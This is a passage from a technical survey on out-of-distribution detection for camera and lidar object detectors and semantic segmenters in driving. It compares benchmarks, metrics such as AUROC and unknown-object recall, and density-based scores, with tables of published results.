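AUROC and FPR95 leave out images in which the detector boxes nothing. Lee, Park and Kang's BDD100K benchmark compares 206,339 ID detections with only 2,382 OOD detections from MS-COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages. An image with a detection can also contain an object the detector missed. Montoya and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector boxes none of the camels but reports a car that is not there. A score that flags the false car improves AUROC, although the camels remain undetected.

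To count objects instead of detections, Montoya and colleagues compare the boxes with the labelled unknown objects, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. Let $T$ be the number of objects that are boxed and flagged as unknown, $M$ the number boxed but accepted as known, and $D$ the number without a matching box. Then

$$\text{unknown recall}=\frac{T}{T+M+D},\qquad \text{normalised open-set error}=\frac{M}{T+M+D},$$

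and the rest of the objects were ignored.

The FindMeIfYouCan benchmark has 7,767 images in three groups. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, "near" images contain unknown objects that resemble a known class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions), while "far" images contain only objects less similar to the known classes. The "farther" images are for detectors trained on BDD100K. They are named for their low similarity to driving footage, as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

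The table shows what happened to the unknown objects in the MS-COCO images. The last column is the remainder after the first two outcomes.

| Detector and group | Score | Flagged as unknown | Accepted as known | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, near | Mahalanobis | 0.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, near | Energy | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, far | Mahalanobis | 0.1% | 20.6% | 79.3% |
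| Faster R-CNN, far | Energy | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, farther | Mahalanobis | 3.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, farther | Energy | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| RT-DETR, farther | Mahalanobis | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |
| RT-DETR, farther | Energy | 0.0% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The last column should not depend on the score, since both scores use the same boxes. The small differences may come from objects with several boxes.

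With Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, even a perfect scoring method could flag only about 5% of the unknown objects. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.5% but a recall of 3.1%. The gap between AUROC and recall is even wider for YOLOv8. Its best AUROC was 98.2% on MS-COCO and 99.6% on OpenImages, but the highest recall reported for any scoring method was 4.8%.

Near objects are easier to find than far ones because the detector boxes more of them, but it also mistakes more of them for known objects. AUROC hardly reflects this difference. For the energy score on Faster R-CNN, recall fell from 24.8% on near objects to 9.9% on far ones, while AUROC fell only from 86.5% to 82.3%. The farther group is harder to compare with the other two because the detector's training data and known classes also change.

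Feature-based scores found about 9% of the farther objects on average across detectors, compared with about 3% for output-based scores. Most of this advantage comes from RT-DETR. On the unmodified Faster R-CNN, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score perform equally on the MS-COCO images, and the energy score does better on OpenImages (3.4% against 1.8%). RT-DETR's earlier training on MS-COCO may also explain why it boxes more of these objects.

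These recall figures depend on every unknown object being labelled. On the farther MS-COCO images, only 21% of the Faster R-CNN boxes flagged by Mahalanobis distance matched a labelled unknown object. The others include false detections and badly placed boxes, but some may contain unknown objects that nobody labelled.

### Known objects in the OOD images

For PASCAL-VOC, Montoya and colleagues counted 106 supposedly OOD images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, and four with other known classes. For BDD100K, they removed the images with people, which left 1,873 of 1,880 images from MS-COCO and 1,695 of 1,761 from OpenImages.

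In an audit, He and colleagues found known objects in 104 of 1,852 OpenImages photographs (5.6%), but these objects made up about 13% of what YOLO detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K detected in the collection. Known objects are over-represented among the detections because detectors are good at boxing them and often ignore unknown ones. Accepting them as known counts as an error, which raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K and made the scores look worse than they were.

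Unknown objects in the ID images cause a different error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 "ID" detections are unknown objects and have the largest distances. A threshold that rejects 5% of all detections rejects these 100 and only 400 of the 9,900 known objects, or about 4%. The threshold is looser than intended, so more unknown objects pass in the OOD test. He et al. estimated how many unknown objects the ID images contain, but not how much they shift the threshold.

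To reduce false detections, they fine-tune the YOLO detector on images of objects that resemble the known classes and train it to treat these objects as background. Together with an OOD filter, this reduced false detections of unknown objects by 88% on the BDD100K task. The metric counts only boxes that keep a known label, so ignoring an unknown object lowers the count as much as flagging it does. The fine-tuning helps prevent emergency braking for a pedestrian who is not there, but it also makes the detector more likely to ignore a real obstacle.

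### Unknown objects in street scenes

*OoDIS* tests more directly how often detectors miss obstacles on the road, which general photographs cannot show. It adds labels for individual objects to three road-anomaly datasets, and its evaluation weights small and large objects equally. Current methods do especially badly on small and distant objects.

Ilyas and colleagues used the OoDIS protocol to compare three detectors trained on NuImages: a plain detector, VOS, and their own SynOE-OD, which learns painted outliers as an extra class. They also tested on LostAndFound, a dataset of small road hazards. They counted every box from the plain detector as a prediction of "unknown", whatever its label.

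| Test set | Detector | Unknown objects found | Recall | False positives | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Plain | 142 of 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 11.3% |
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 of 557 | 2.9% | 17 | 1.4% |
| RoadObstacle | SynOE-OD | 474 of 557 | 85.2% | 471 | 47.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | Plain | 445 of 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 2.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 of 731 | 39.8% | 2,359 | 2.2% |
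| RoadAnomaly | SynOE-OD | 419 of 731 | 57.3% | 1,222 | 25.2% |
| LostAndFound | Plain | 553 of 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 5.4% |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 of 1,928 | 17.3% | 921 | 2.1% |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 1,245 of 1,928 | 64.6% | 2,565 | 29.8% |

Scoring the plain detector's boxes cannot raise its recall. On RoadObstacle, a density score could remove some of the 144 false positives, but recall would still be at most 25.5%. VOS's recall is harder to interpret because the counts don't separate objects it never boxed from objects it boxed but classified as known.

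SynOE-OD clearly finds the most objects on RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, but about half of its boxes on RoadObstacle and two-thirds on LostAndFound are false positives. VOS produces far fewer false positives on both. On RoadAnomaly, the plain detector finds slightly more objects than SynOE-OD, but with more than five times as many false positives. All of the plain detector's boxes count as "unknown", so every ordinary car it detects correctly is a false positive. A good density score could remove many of these, so scoring could help much more on RoadAnomaly than on RoadObstacle.

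The type of object probably explains much of the difference. RoadObstacle shows isolated objects on the road ahead, similar to those Ilyas and colleagues painted into their training images. RoadAnomaly includes dense groups such as flocks of sheep, while the training images contain at most three painted objects each. Object size also matters, since the best SynOE-OD model on RoadAnomaly had an AP of 64.2% for large objects but only 7.4% for small ones.

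### Getting a box around the unknown object

Lowering the confidence threshold requires no retraining. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (Pershouse, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple version with a Faster R-CNN trained on 20 of the 80 MS-COCO classes. Treating every detection with a confidence below 0.2 as unknown found 17.9% of the unknown objects, more than several purpose-built methods did. The paper's metrics do not count false "unknown" boxes, which are the main drawback of lowering the threshold. A density model fitted to known objects may not remove these boxes, because an ordinary patch of wall may also have features unlike those of a car. Lowering the threshold also cannot recover an object that the proposal stage has discarded.

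Class-agnostic proposals change that stage. Pershouse and colleagues replace its choice between object and background with a prediction of how central a position is within an object's box. If the position lies $l$, $r$, $t$ and $b$ from the left, right, top and bottom edges, the target is

$$\text{centerness}=\sqrt{\frac{\min(l,r)}{\max(l,r)}\cdot\frac{\min(t,b)}{\max(t,b)}} .$$

The target is 1 at the centre of the box. It falls to 0.58 at a position 20 pixels from the left edge, 60 from the right and halfway down. Training uses only positions inside labelled boxes, so this part of the network never learns that an unlabelled dog is background.

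The resulting detector, OW-RCNN, found 37.7% of the unknown objects. It also fits Gaussian mixtures to the logits, as GMM-Det does, but recall was 37.6% without them. The mixtures mainly reduced the number of unknown objects labelled as known, from 7,061 to 6,957. The new proposals lowered mAP on known classes from 64.9% to 62.9%, and some of the boxes labelled unknown contained only a leg, an eye or a patch of background.

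*Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) combined class-agnostic proposals with virtual outliers. With BDD100K as in-distribution data and MS-COCO as out-of-distribution data, the flow-based version had an average recall of 15.9% on unknown objects, compared with 10.5% for SIREN, the best of the ordinary detectors. Average recall here allows up to 100 boxes per image and averages over several overlap thresholds. On known objects, the Gaussian version's average recall was 45.9%, compared with 51.8% for SIREN. But on PASCAL-VOC, VOS found more unknown objects than either version.

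Training on outliers can also teach the detector to box unknown objects. Dream-Box trains only the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN on generated outliers, while SynOE-OD trains the whole detector to find them as an additional class. Adding this class lowered SynOE-OD's mAP on known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars and 3.5 for bicycles, partly because some painted objects replaced known ones in the training images. Using a quarter of the painted images lowered mAP by only 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit, with an AP of 46.4% on RoadObstacle instead of 48.7%. The training boxes must be accurate. When Ilyas and colleagues used the original painting regions as boxes instead of fitting them to the objects, AP on RoadObstacle dropped from 46.9% to 1.3%.

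Open-vocabulary detectors search for objects named in a text prompt instead of using a fixed class list. One of them, Grounding DINO, reached an AP of 48.3% on RoadObstacle and 19.5% on RoadAnomaly without training on outliers. But nobody can name an unexpected object in advance, and the results depend on the wording. Even after fine-tuning on painted outliers, renaming the additional class from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP by 5.5 points on RoadAnomaly and lowered it by 1.7 points on LostAndFound.

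Scoring every pixel requires no proposals, so an object the detector never boxes still receives a score. The pixels must then be grouped into objects, which is difficult. In the OoDIS results on RoadObstacle, UGainS, which builds object masks from pixel uncertainty, had an AP of 8.1%, compared with 48.5% for the best open-vocabulary method that used no outlier training.

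## Does density scoring work in lidar 3D detectors?

A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, the strength of the returned light. A lidar detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the objects in the cloud. Density scores use its features much as they use a camera detector's, but the published results vary widely. A normalizing flow's AUROC is about 92% in one study and 67% in another, and the definition of "out-of-distribution" differs between the two.

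### Reading a feature vector for a 3D box

Lidar points do not lie on a regular grid, so most detectors first impose one. PointPillars divides the ground into small squares and treats all the points above a square as one vertical pillar. A small network turns each pillar into a feature vector. Together the vectors form a bird's-eye-view map of the scene, which ordinary image convolutions can process. CenterPoint, which most of the later studies use, works with either pillars or voxels (small three-dimensional cells). It predicts heatmaps whose peaks mark the centres of objects.

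Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, were the first to adapt classifier scores to a lidar 3D detector. Their detector, PointPillars, attaches several reference boxes to each position on its feature map. For each detection, Huang et al. find the reference box that produced it and take the feature vector at that box's position. To fit the density, they collect the vectors at all positions whose reference boxes match a labelled object. One car can supply several vectors, which they treat as independent.

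*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) took 512 features from CenterPoint at the centre of the predicted box, interpolating between neighbouring positions. A single position may miss part of a large object. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) tried taking the maximum of each feature over a 3 × 3 block of positions. This raised AUROC from 85.2% to 88.7% for a small classifier trained on labelled unknown objects.

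### Distance changes the features

A lidar's beams spread out at fixed angles. An object of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $R$ therefore returns about

$$n\approx\frac{w}{R\,\Delta\theta}\cdot\frac{h}{R\,\Delta\varphi}$$

points, where $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\varphi$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between measurements, in radians. Doubling the distance divides the number of points by four. For example, with measurements 0.4° apart horizontally and 1.3° apart vertically, a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall returns about 64 points at 10 m, 16 at 20 m and 4 at 40 m.

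Real obstacles are often at the sparse end of this range. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a lidar dataset of unexpected objects on and near roads, includes anomalies up to 150 m ahead of the car. Most have very few lidar points, and the benchmark evaluates only those with more than five.

A density model that doesn't account for distance from the sensor must treat cars with many lidar points and cars with few as normal, which can hide unknown objects. Suppose near and far cars are equally common, and along one feature axis near cars have a mean of 0, far cars have a mean of 4, and each group has variance 1. The pooled mean is then 2 and the pooled variance is 5. A nearby unknown object at 4 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only $(4-2)^2/5=0.8$ under the pooled model, but 16 under a model of near cars alone.

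None of the lidar detection studies discussed here corrects a density score for distance, and none reports how well it recognises unknown objects at different distances. *HeAL3D* (2025) comes closest to such a correction by raising a box's uncertainty when the box is far away or contains few points, but it uses this uncertainty to choose which scans people should label, not to detect unknown objects.

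PLUM ranks camera boxes against others of similar size. A lidar version would have to group boxes by distance or number of points instead, because an object's 3D box does not shrink with distance as its image does.

### Using the same distance to train a detector

Perez, Agudo and colleagues, in *Class Prototypical Loss for Enhanced Feature Separation in 3D Object Detection*, use the Mahalanobis distance to make CenterPoint more accurate on known classes. They describe each object with 330 features taken from five points on its box. After a first stage of training, they compute a mean $\mu_c$ and a separate covariance $\Sigma_c$ for each class. The second stage adds the loss

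$$\mathcal L_{\text{CP}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(f_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma_{y_i}^{-1}(f_i-\mu_{y_i})},$$

which pulls each labelled object towards the mean of its class.

Only objects with at least 60 lidar points contribute to the means and covariances, but the loss applies to all labelled objects. Training therefore pulls the features of sparse objects towards those of dense ones, which may reduce the effect of an object's distance from the sensor. On nuScenes, mean average precision rose from 42.7% to 46.6% with one lidar scan as input, and from 67.0% to 68.8% with ten merged scans. The larger gain with one scan fits this explanation, although the two experiments also differ in other settings.

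Recomputing the covariances during training creates a feedback loop. The loss shrinks the covariances, which gives the same displacement a larger Mahalanobis distance and so strengthens the loss. Perez and colleagues prevent this by fixing the overall scale of the inverse covariance, and they add a second loss that keeps the classes apart. They did not test unknown objects, so it is unclear whether the tighter classes would help a density score.

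### Huang and colleagues' test with inserted objects

KITTI labels only a few classes, so Huang and colleagues created a test by inserting unknown objects into its scans. Some objects came from the driving simulator CARLA, and others were unusual vehicles, such as diggers and scooters, from the Waymo driving dataset. They also used objects that KITTI's evaluation ignores, and background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, such as bike racks and potted plants.

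They adjusted the intensities to resemble KITTI's and added each object's points to a scan. They placed the object in a random direction but at its original distance from the sensor, so that its point density remained plausible. They accepted an insertion only if the detector reported the object with a confidence above 0.3 and the detector's other detections stayed the same. The test therefore leaves out every unknown object that the detector doesn't box.

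The table gives AUROC for a PointPillars detector of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, averaged over three runs.

| Score | All objects | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.8% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 90.3% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% |

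Overall, the flow matches softmax confidence, and the Mahalanobis distance trails both by about six points. The flow helps most on objects mistaken for pedestrians, where it beats softmax confidence by nine points, but it falls ten points behind on the ignored objects. Huang and colleagues conclude that detecting different kinds of unknown objects may require combining scores.

The figures for the two density scores are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever layer best separated known from unknown objects. For both scores, that layer was the final backbone map. The Mahalanobis distance on the logits did much worse.

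### Can a score recognise the insertion?

A real object blocks the laser and leaves an empty area behind it. Huang and colleagues did not reproduce this shadow, so the scan can still show the road behind an inserted object. Kösel and colleagues argue that the missing shadow and mismatched intensities could reveal that the object was inserted. The feature vector also depends on points around the object, so a score might reflect these artifacts rather than an unfamiliar shape.

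Huang and colleagues argue that leaving out the shadows is acceptable because the detector's training already includes objects pasted into scans without their shadows, a common way to add examples of rare classes. This training may make the detector tolerant of missing shadows, but the density model will still score pasted objects as unusual unless its training features also come from pasted objects.

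The results from Huang and colleagues do not settle whether the scores respond to mismatched data. The Mahalanobis distance does best on objects from the simulator and from Waymo's different sensor, and worst on KITTI objects mistaken for pedestrians, as one would expect if it responded to the mismatch. But it does almost as well on the ignored KITTI objects, and the flow does better on the KITTI objects mistaken for pedestrians than on those from Waymo. Huang and colleagues don't report inserting known cars and pedestrians in the same way, which would be a direct check. If the score also flagged those objects, it would be responding to the insertion.

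*Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations* (2021) suggests that networks can pick up such clues. It trains a network to grade how realistic small regions of a lidar scan look, and the grade can also reveal anomalies. The grade becomes unreliable where points are very sparse, for example beyond 100 m.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues inserted furniture and other computer-generated objects from the ModelNet collection into training scans, then trained a classifier to label them unknown. On real unknown objects in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, its AUROC was 70.6%, compared with 86.8% after training on real unknown objects. They suspect that the synthetic objects differ too much from real ones. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs that an object was inserted, but the choice of objects could also explain the result, since bookshelves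 have little in common with the strollers and school buses in the test.

More careful insertion removes the most obvious clues. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, project the scan and the new object together onto the sensor's grid of beams. This gives the object a realistic scan pattern and accounts for occlusion. They then compute each point's intensity from the material's reflectivity, the surface angle and the distance, and add noise.

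Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, simulate whole scenes in CARLA, including both known and unknown objects. The objects and their surroundings therefore come from the same source, but the results may not carry over to real sensors.

### Virtual outliers and false detections

Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, bring virtual outliers to the lidar detector PV-RCNN++. Their method replaces the Gaussians of VOS with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a feature vector to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. To make an outlier, they take the compressed version $z$ of a known object's features, add noise, and reconstruct:

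$$v=d\big(z+\beta(\alpha+o)\big),$$

where $d$ is the reconstruction network and each entry of $o$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Small values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give outliers close to known objects, and larger values give more distant ones. An added network then learns to give high scores to these outliers and to the features of real false detections, and low scores to correct detections.

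The standard settings are $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, so the noise raises every entry by 0.25 to 1.25. Two such noise vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.87, so the outliers all move in roughly the same direction. Noise that could also be negative would cover more of the space around the known features.

The tests of LS-VOS count any false detection as OOD, whatever the object. A car's box is false if its IoU with the labelled box is below 0.7. A correctly sized box on a 4.5 m car is therefore false if it is more than about 0.8 m too far forward. The results mix background clutter with badly placed boxes on known objects, so they provide little evidence about unknown classes.

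On KITTI, LS-VOS reached an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 94.0% for the detector's own confidence score and 95.1% for VOS. Using random noise as outliers gave 94.8%, about half of LS-VOS's gain over the confidence score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct detections, LS-VOS accepted 26.5% of false ones, compared with 32.3% for the confidence score.

Ordinary density scores did worse than the detector's confidence on KITTI. The flow reached 92.2%, and the Mahalanobis distance did not exceed 86% on KITTI or Waymo. Piroli and colleagues explain the poor results with a two-dimensional plot in which many false detections lie close to correct ones. If a roadside bush detected as a pedestrian has the features of a pedestrian, a density score will not flag the error.

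### Unknown classes in real nuScenes scans

Kösel and colleagues test on unknown classes without inserting objects into the scans. They use rare objects that nuScenes labels but excludes from its detection benchmark. They remove the training data that contains these objects, about 35% of the total, so that the detector does not learn to treat them as background. This lowers the mean average precision on known classes only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

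The validation set has 4,513 unknown objects, but their variety is limited. Pushable or pullable objects, such as carts, account for 3,332 and debris for 620, while only 37 are animals. Taha and colleagues also criticise this kind of protocol because it restricts the unknown objects to classes already in the dataset. The test matches a detection to a labelled object if their centres are within 0.5 m of each other when seen from above, and ignores unmatched detections.

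Kösel and colleagues' own method trains a small classifier on distorted known objects. It stretches or shrinks cars, pedestrians and other objects by a different factor along each axis, and labels the results as unknown. The classifier receives the 512 map features, the box, the logits and the predicted class.

The later method ALOOD trains on known objects only. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, describe each known object in a sentence that gives its class and sometimes its position, size and orientation. The text half of CLIP turns the sentence into a vector. A linear layer then learns to map the object's lidar features, together with its box and some information about the whole scene, to a vector $v$ that points in a similar direction. At test time, ALOOD compares $v$ with the text vectors $t_c$ for "This object is a car" and the other nine known classes:

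$$s=\lVert v\rVert\,\max_c\frac{v^\top t_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert}=\max_c\frac{v^\top t_c}{\lVert t_c\rVert}.$$

A low score suggests an unknown object. The length of $v$ cancels, as the right-hand side shows. Since $v$ is a linear function of the combined object features, the score is the largest of ten linear functions of those features, like the highest logit of a classifier. ALOOD therefore has the same limitation as scores computed from the logits.

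The next table compares the methods on two versions of CenterPoint. FPR95 again counts known objects as positive.

| Score | Voxels: FPR95 | Voxels: AUROC | Pillars: FPR95 | Pillars: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 44.6% | 88.9% | 46.0% | 90.4% |
| Energy score | 73.8% | 82.2% | 89.2% | 78.8% |
| Normalizing flow | 85.9% | 67.0% | – | – |
| Classifier trained on distorted objects | 37.0% | 89.0% | 66.7% | 84.2% |
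| ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 91.2% |

The flow, the only density score in this comparison, does worst by a wide margin. Its AUROC has a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five training runs, which suggests an unstable fit, so part of the gap to the 90.3% on KITTI may come from how the flow was trained on these features. The two tests also differ in detector, sensor and number of known classes, so the drop does not prove that the flow had relied on signs of insertion. Kösel and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours on nuScenes.

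ALOOD is more consistent than the classifier trained on distorted objects, which does worse than softmax confidence on the pillar version. ALOOD's AUROC is only modestly better than that of softmax confidence, but its FPR95 is about seven points lower on both versions. Much of this advantage comes from using the box as an input. Without it, ALOOD's FPR95 on the voxel version rises to 46.4%, slightly worse than softmax confidence. The box gives the object's position, so the network could learn to allow for distance, but it also gives the size, which may be enough to identify a cart. It is also unclear how much the language vectors contribute, because the study includes no ordinary linear classifier with the same inputs.

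### Detection settings can change the result

Lidar detectors also leave many unknown objects without a box. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that CenterPoint's detections matched only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes and 24.1% of those in Argoverse 2.

They also varied the detector's confidence threshold and the distance within which a detection counts as a match, using their own classifier on Argoverse 2. With strict settings (a threshold of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5 m), AUROC was 93.6%, but the detections matched only 7.6% of the unknown objects. With the loosest settings, they matched 38.9%, and AUROC fell to 84.9%. The strict settings raise AUROC by removing difficult objects from the test, so AUROC values from different lidar studies are comparable only if the studies use the same settings.

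### Scoring lidar points without boxes

A lidar segmenter assigns a class to every point, so it can also score objects that a detector would ignore. Mosco and colleagues' method, LIDO, uses two outputs for each point. The first output measures how far the point's features are from the average direction of the nearest class, and multiplies this by the entropy of the class probabilities. The second uses the length of a separate feature vector $f'$. Training pushes the squared length above $r=5$ for known points, and the score is

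$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lVert f'\rVert^2}{r}\right).$$

A short vector therefore suggests an anomaly. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) similarly flags voxels whose features lie near the centre of feature space.

On the STU validation set, AP over points was 14.8% for LIDO's first score, 16.7% for the second and 27.5% for their average. On the test set, the average reached 15.0%, compared with 5.2% for an ensemble of segmenters. The ensemble did better on single objects that Mosco and colleagues had inserted into nuScenes scans, reaching 18.3% compared with LIDO's 6.8%. The nuScenes sensor has 32 beams, compared with 128 for STU, and Mosco and colleagues suspect that sparser scans make it harder to learn the class averages. They also identify sparse, distant points as a cause of false alarms.

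Training on artificial anomalies has produced much better results on the same STU test. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raise random patches of road into smooth, irregular bumps and train the segmenter to treat them as unknown. Combined with a learned correction for differences between classes, this reaches an AP of 61.3%. The bumps are made of points from the original scan and keep their measured intensities, so the method avoids mixing data from different sensors.

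## How is feature density scored for every pixel?

A segmenter can score an unknown object that a detector never draws a box around, but the segmenter's features lie on a grid much coarser than the image. In a ResNet-50 encoder, neighbouring features are 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels apart, depending on the stage. For a 1280 × 720 image, the finest of these grids has 320 × 180 positions. Density scores typically use features spaced 8 to 32 pixels apart.

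The density model treats the feature vector at each position as one sample and produces a small map of scores. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges this map by filling the pixels between positions with weighted averages of the nearest scores.

### Small obstacles and class boundaries

The coarse grid makes small, distant obstacles hard to detect. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object $w$ metres wide and $R$ metres away is $2000\,w/R$ pixels wide. A box 0.3 m wide and tall therefore covers 10 × 10 pixels at 60 m. If grid positions are 16 pixels apart, the box fills at most 39% of one position's patch. If the feature vector simply blended box and road by area, it would move only 39% of the way from the road features to the box features. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the road mean would then be 15% of the squared distance for a box that filled the patch.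 Real networks don't blend features this simply, because each vector also depends on pixels outside its patch.

Enlarging the score map adds a second error. Suppose one position has a high score and all its neighbours score zero. After bilinear interpolation, about 157 pixels have at least half the peak score, although the box covers only 100. The peak also lies at the centre of the patch, wherever the box is.

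Blending can also cause false alarms where two known classes meet. If the road and car means are 10 standard deviations apart, a vector halfway between them is 5 standard deviations from both, even though the patch contains only road and car. In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay found that none of their methods could reliably tell class boundaries from unknown objects. Removing the boundaries with standard image filters improved their metrics by only about 0.001. Shadows and distant objects also caused false alarms.

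Output-based scores have the same trouble at boundaries, where no single label is certain. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates other failures. A segmenter may label a whole bird "person" or merge boxes on the street into the road, and its softmax can be confident in both cases. If it instead splits a dog into patches of person, vegetation and terrain, the uncertainty rises. Feature density is potentially most useful for the bird and the boxes, where softmax uncertainty can be low.

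### Gaussian scores for segmenters

Angus and colleagues adapt the Mahalanobis distance by giving each class $c$ a separate mean $\mu_{c,i}$ at every map position $i$, but only one covariance $\Sigma_c$:

$$D_i^2=\min_c\,(f_i-\mu_{c,i})^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(f_i-\mu_{c,i}).$$

Position can matter because road usually fills the bottom of the image and sky the top. In early tests, using a separate mean for each class at each position, with a covariance shared across positions, worked better than using one mean per class everywhere or estimating a separate covariance at each position. But rare classes have too few examples to estimate so many means reliably. The Cityscapes training set has only 168 trains, so there may be positions where none appears.

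The means also take up a lot of memory. On a map one-eighth the width and height of a Cityscapes image, storing them for 19 classes and 512 features takes about 319 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at four bytes each. Angus and colleagues added a layer that reduces the features from 512 to 32, which would cut this to 80 MB. The segmenter's mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, fell only from 67.2% to 67.0%.

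Angus and colleagues tested the score on two datasets. The Mahalanobis distance outperformed both softmax confidence and ODIN on SUN, a set of indoor and outdoor photographs with thousands of labels, most of which are absent from Cityscapes. It did worse than both on the India Driving Dataset, which tests whether a score can tell auto-rickshaws from cars. ODIN had an advantage because they tuned it on OOD images. Still, the results suggest that the distance handles unfamiliar scenes better than an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a car.

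*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) uses Mahalanobis distance to withhold unreliable labels. The method fits a Gaussian for each class to the segmenter's 19 class outputs, using up to a million correctly classified training pixels. At test time, it measures each pixel's distance to the Gaussian of its predicted class and rejects the pixel if the distance is too large. Like any output-based score, this distance misses feature changes that don't alter the last layer's output. Softmax outputs also sum to one, so their covariance matrix has no exact inverse, which the distance formula requires.

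Lowering the threshold rejects more pixels and should leave fewer errors. Henriksson and colleagues plot this trade-off as risk against coverage. Risk is one minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, and coverage is the share of labelled pixels that still receive a prediction. Their example safety requirement is at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. The table shows the coverage at 15% risk for three segmenters trained on Cityscapes.

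| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet | DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On Cityscapes, rejecting under 1% of the pixels lowers PSPNet's risk from 17.5% to 15%. Reaching 15% on BDD100K's American images requires rejecting almost every pixel, and the best segmenter has a risk of 28.6% when it keeps half of them. Stricter thresholds raised PSPNet's risk on several datasets because they removed more correct labels than wrong ones.

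This experiment measures ordinary labelling errors under a change of camera, place and annotation rules, so it provides little evidence about unknown objects. The published curves also overstate performance, because Henriksson and colleagues set 60 thresholds for each image between that image's smallest and largest distances. They acknowledge that this is not feasible in a moving car.

### Gaussian mixtures as the classifier

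These Gaussian scores describe outputs or features that a softmax classifier has already shaped. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, instead replace the softmax layer with density models and train the features to suit them. A small layer compresses each pixel's features to 64 numbers. Each class then has five Gaussians with diagonal covariances and equal weights:

$$p(f\mid c)=\frac15\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathcal N(f;\mu_{cm},\Sigma_{cm}).$$

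With equal class priors, Bayes' rule assigns a pixel to the class with the highest density. If even that density is low, the pixel counts as anomalous, so segmentation and anomaly scoring use the same model.

Training updates the Gaussians and the features separately. An expectation–maximisation step assigns each class's stored feature vectors to its five Gaussians according to their densities, giving each Gaussian an equal share. It then recomputes the means and variances from these assignments and moves the old values 0.1% of the way towards the new ones. The usual classification loss updates only the feature network. Each Gaussian has a memory of 32,000 vectors. To limit near-duplicates, no image contributes more than 100 pixels per class.

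The table compares anomaly scores on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found and on RoadAnomaly. FPR95 here counts anomalous pixels as positive.

| Method | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: AP | RoadAnomaly: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, DeepLabV3+ | 6.0% | 45.6% | 20.6% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, DeepLabV3+ | 27.8% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 59.2% |
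| GMMSeg, DeepLabV3+ | 43.5% | 13.1% | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| GMMSeg, SegFormer | 50.0% | 12.6% | 57.7% | 44.3% |

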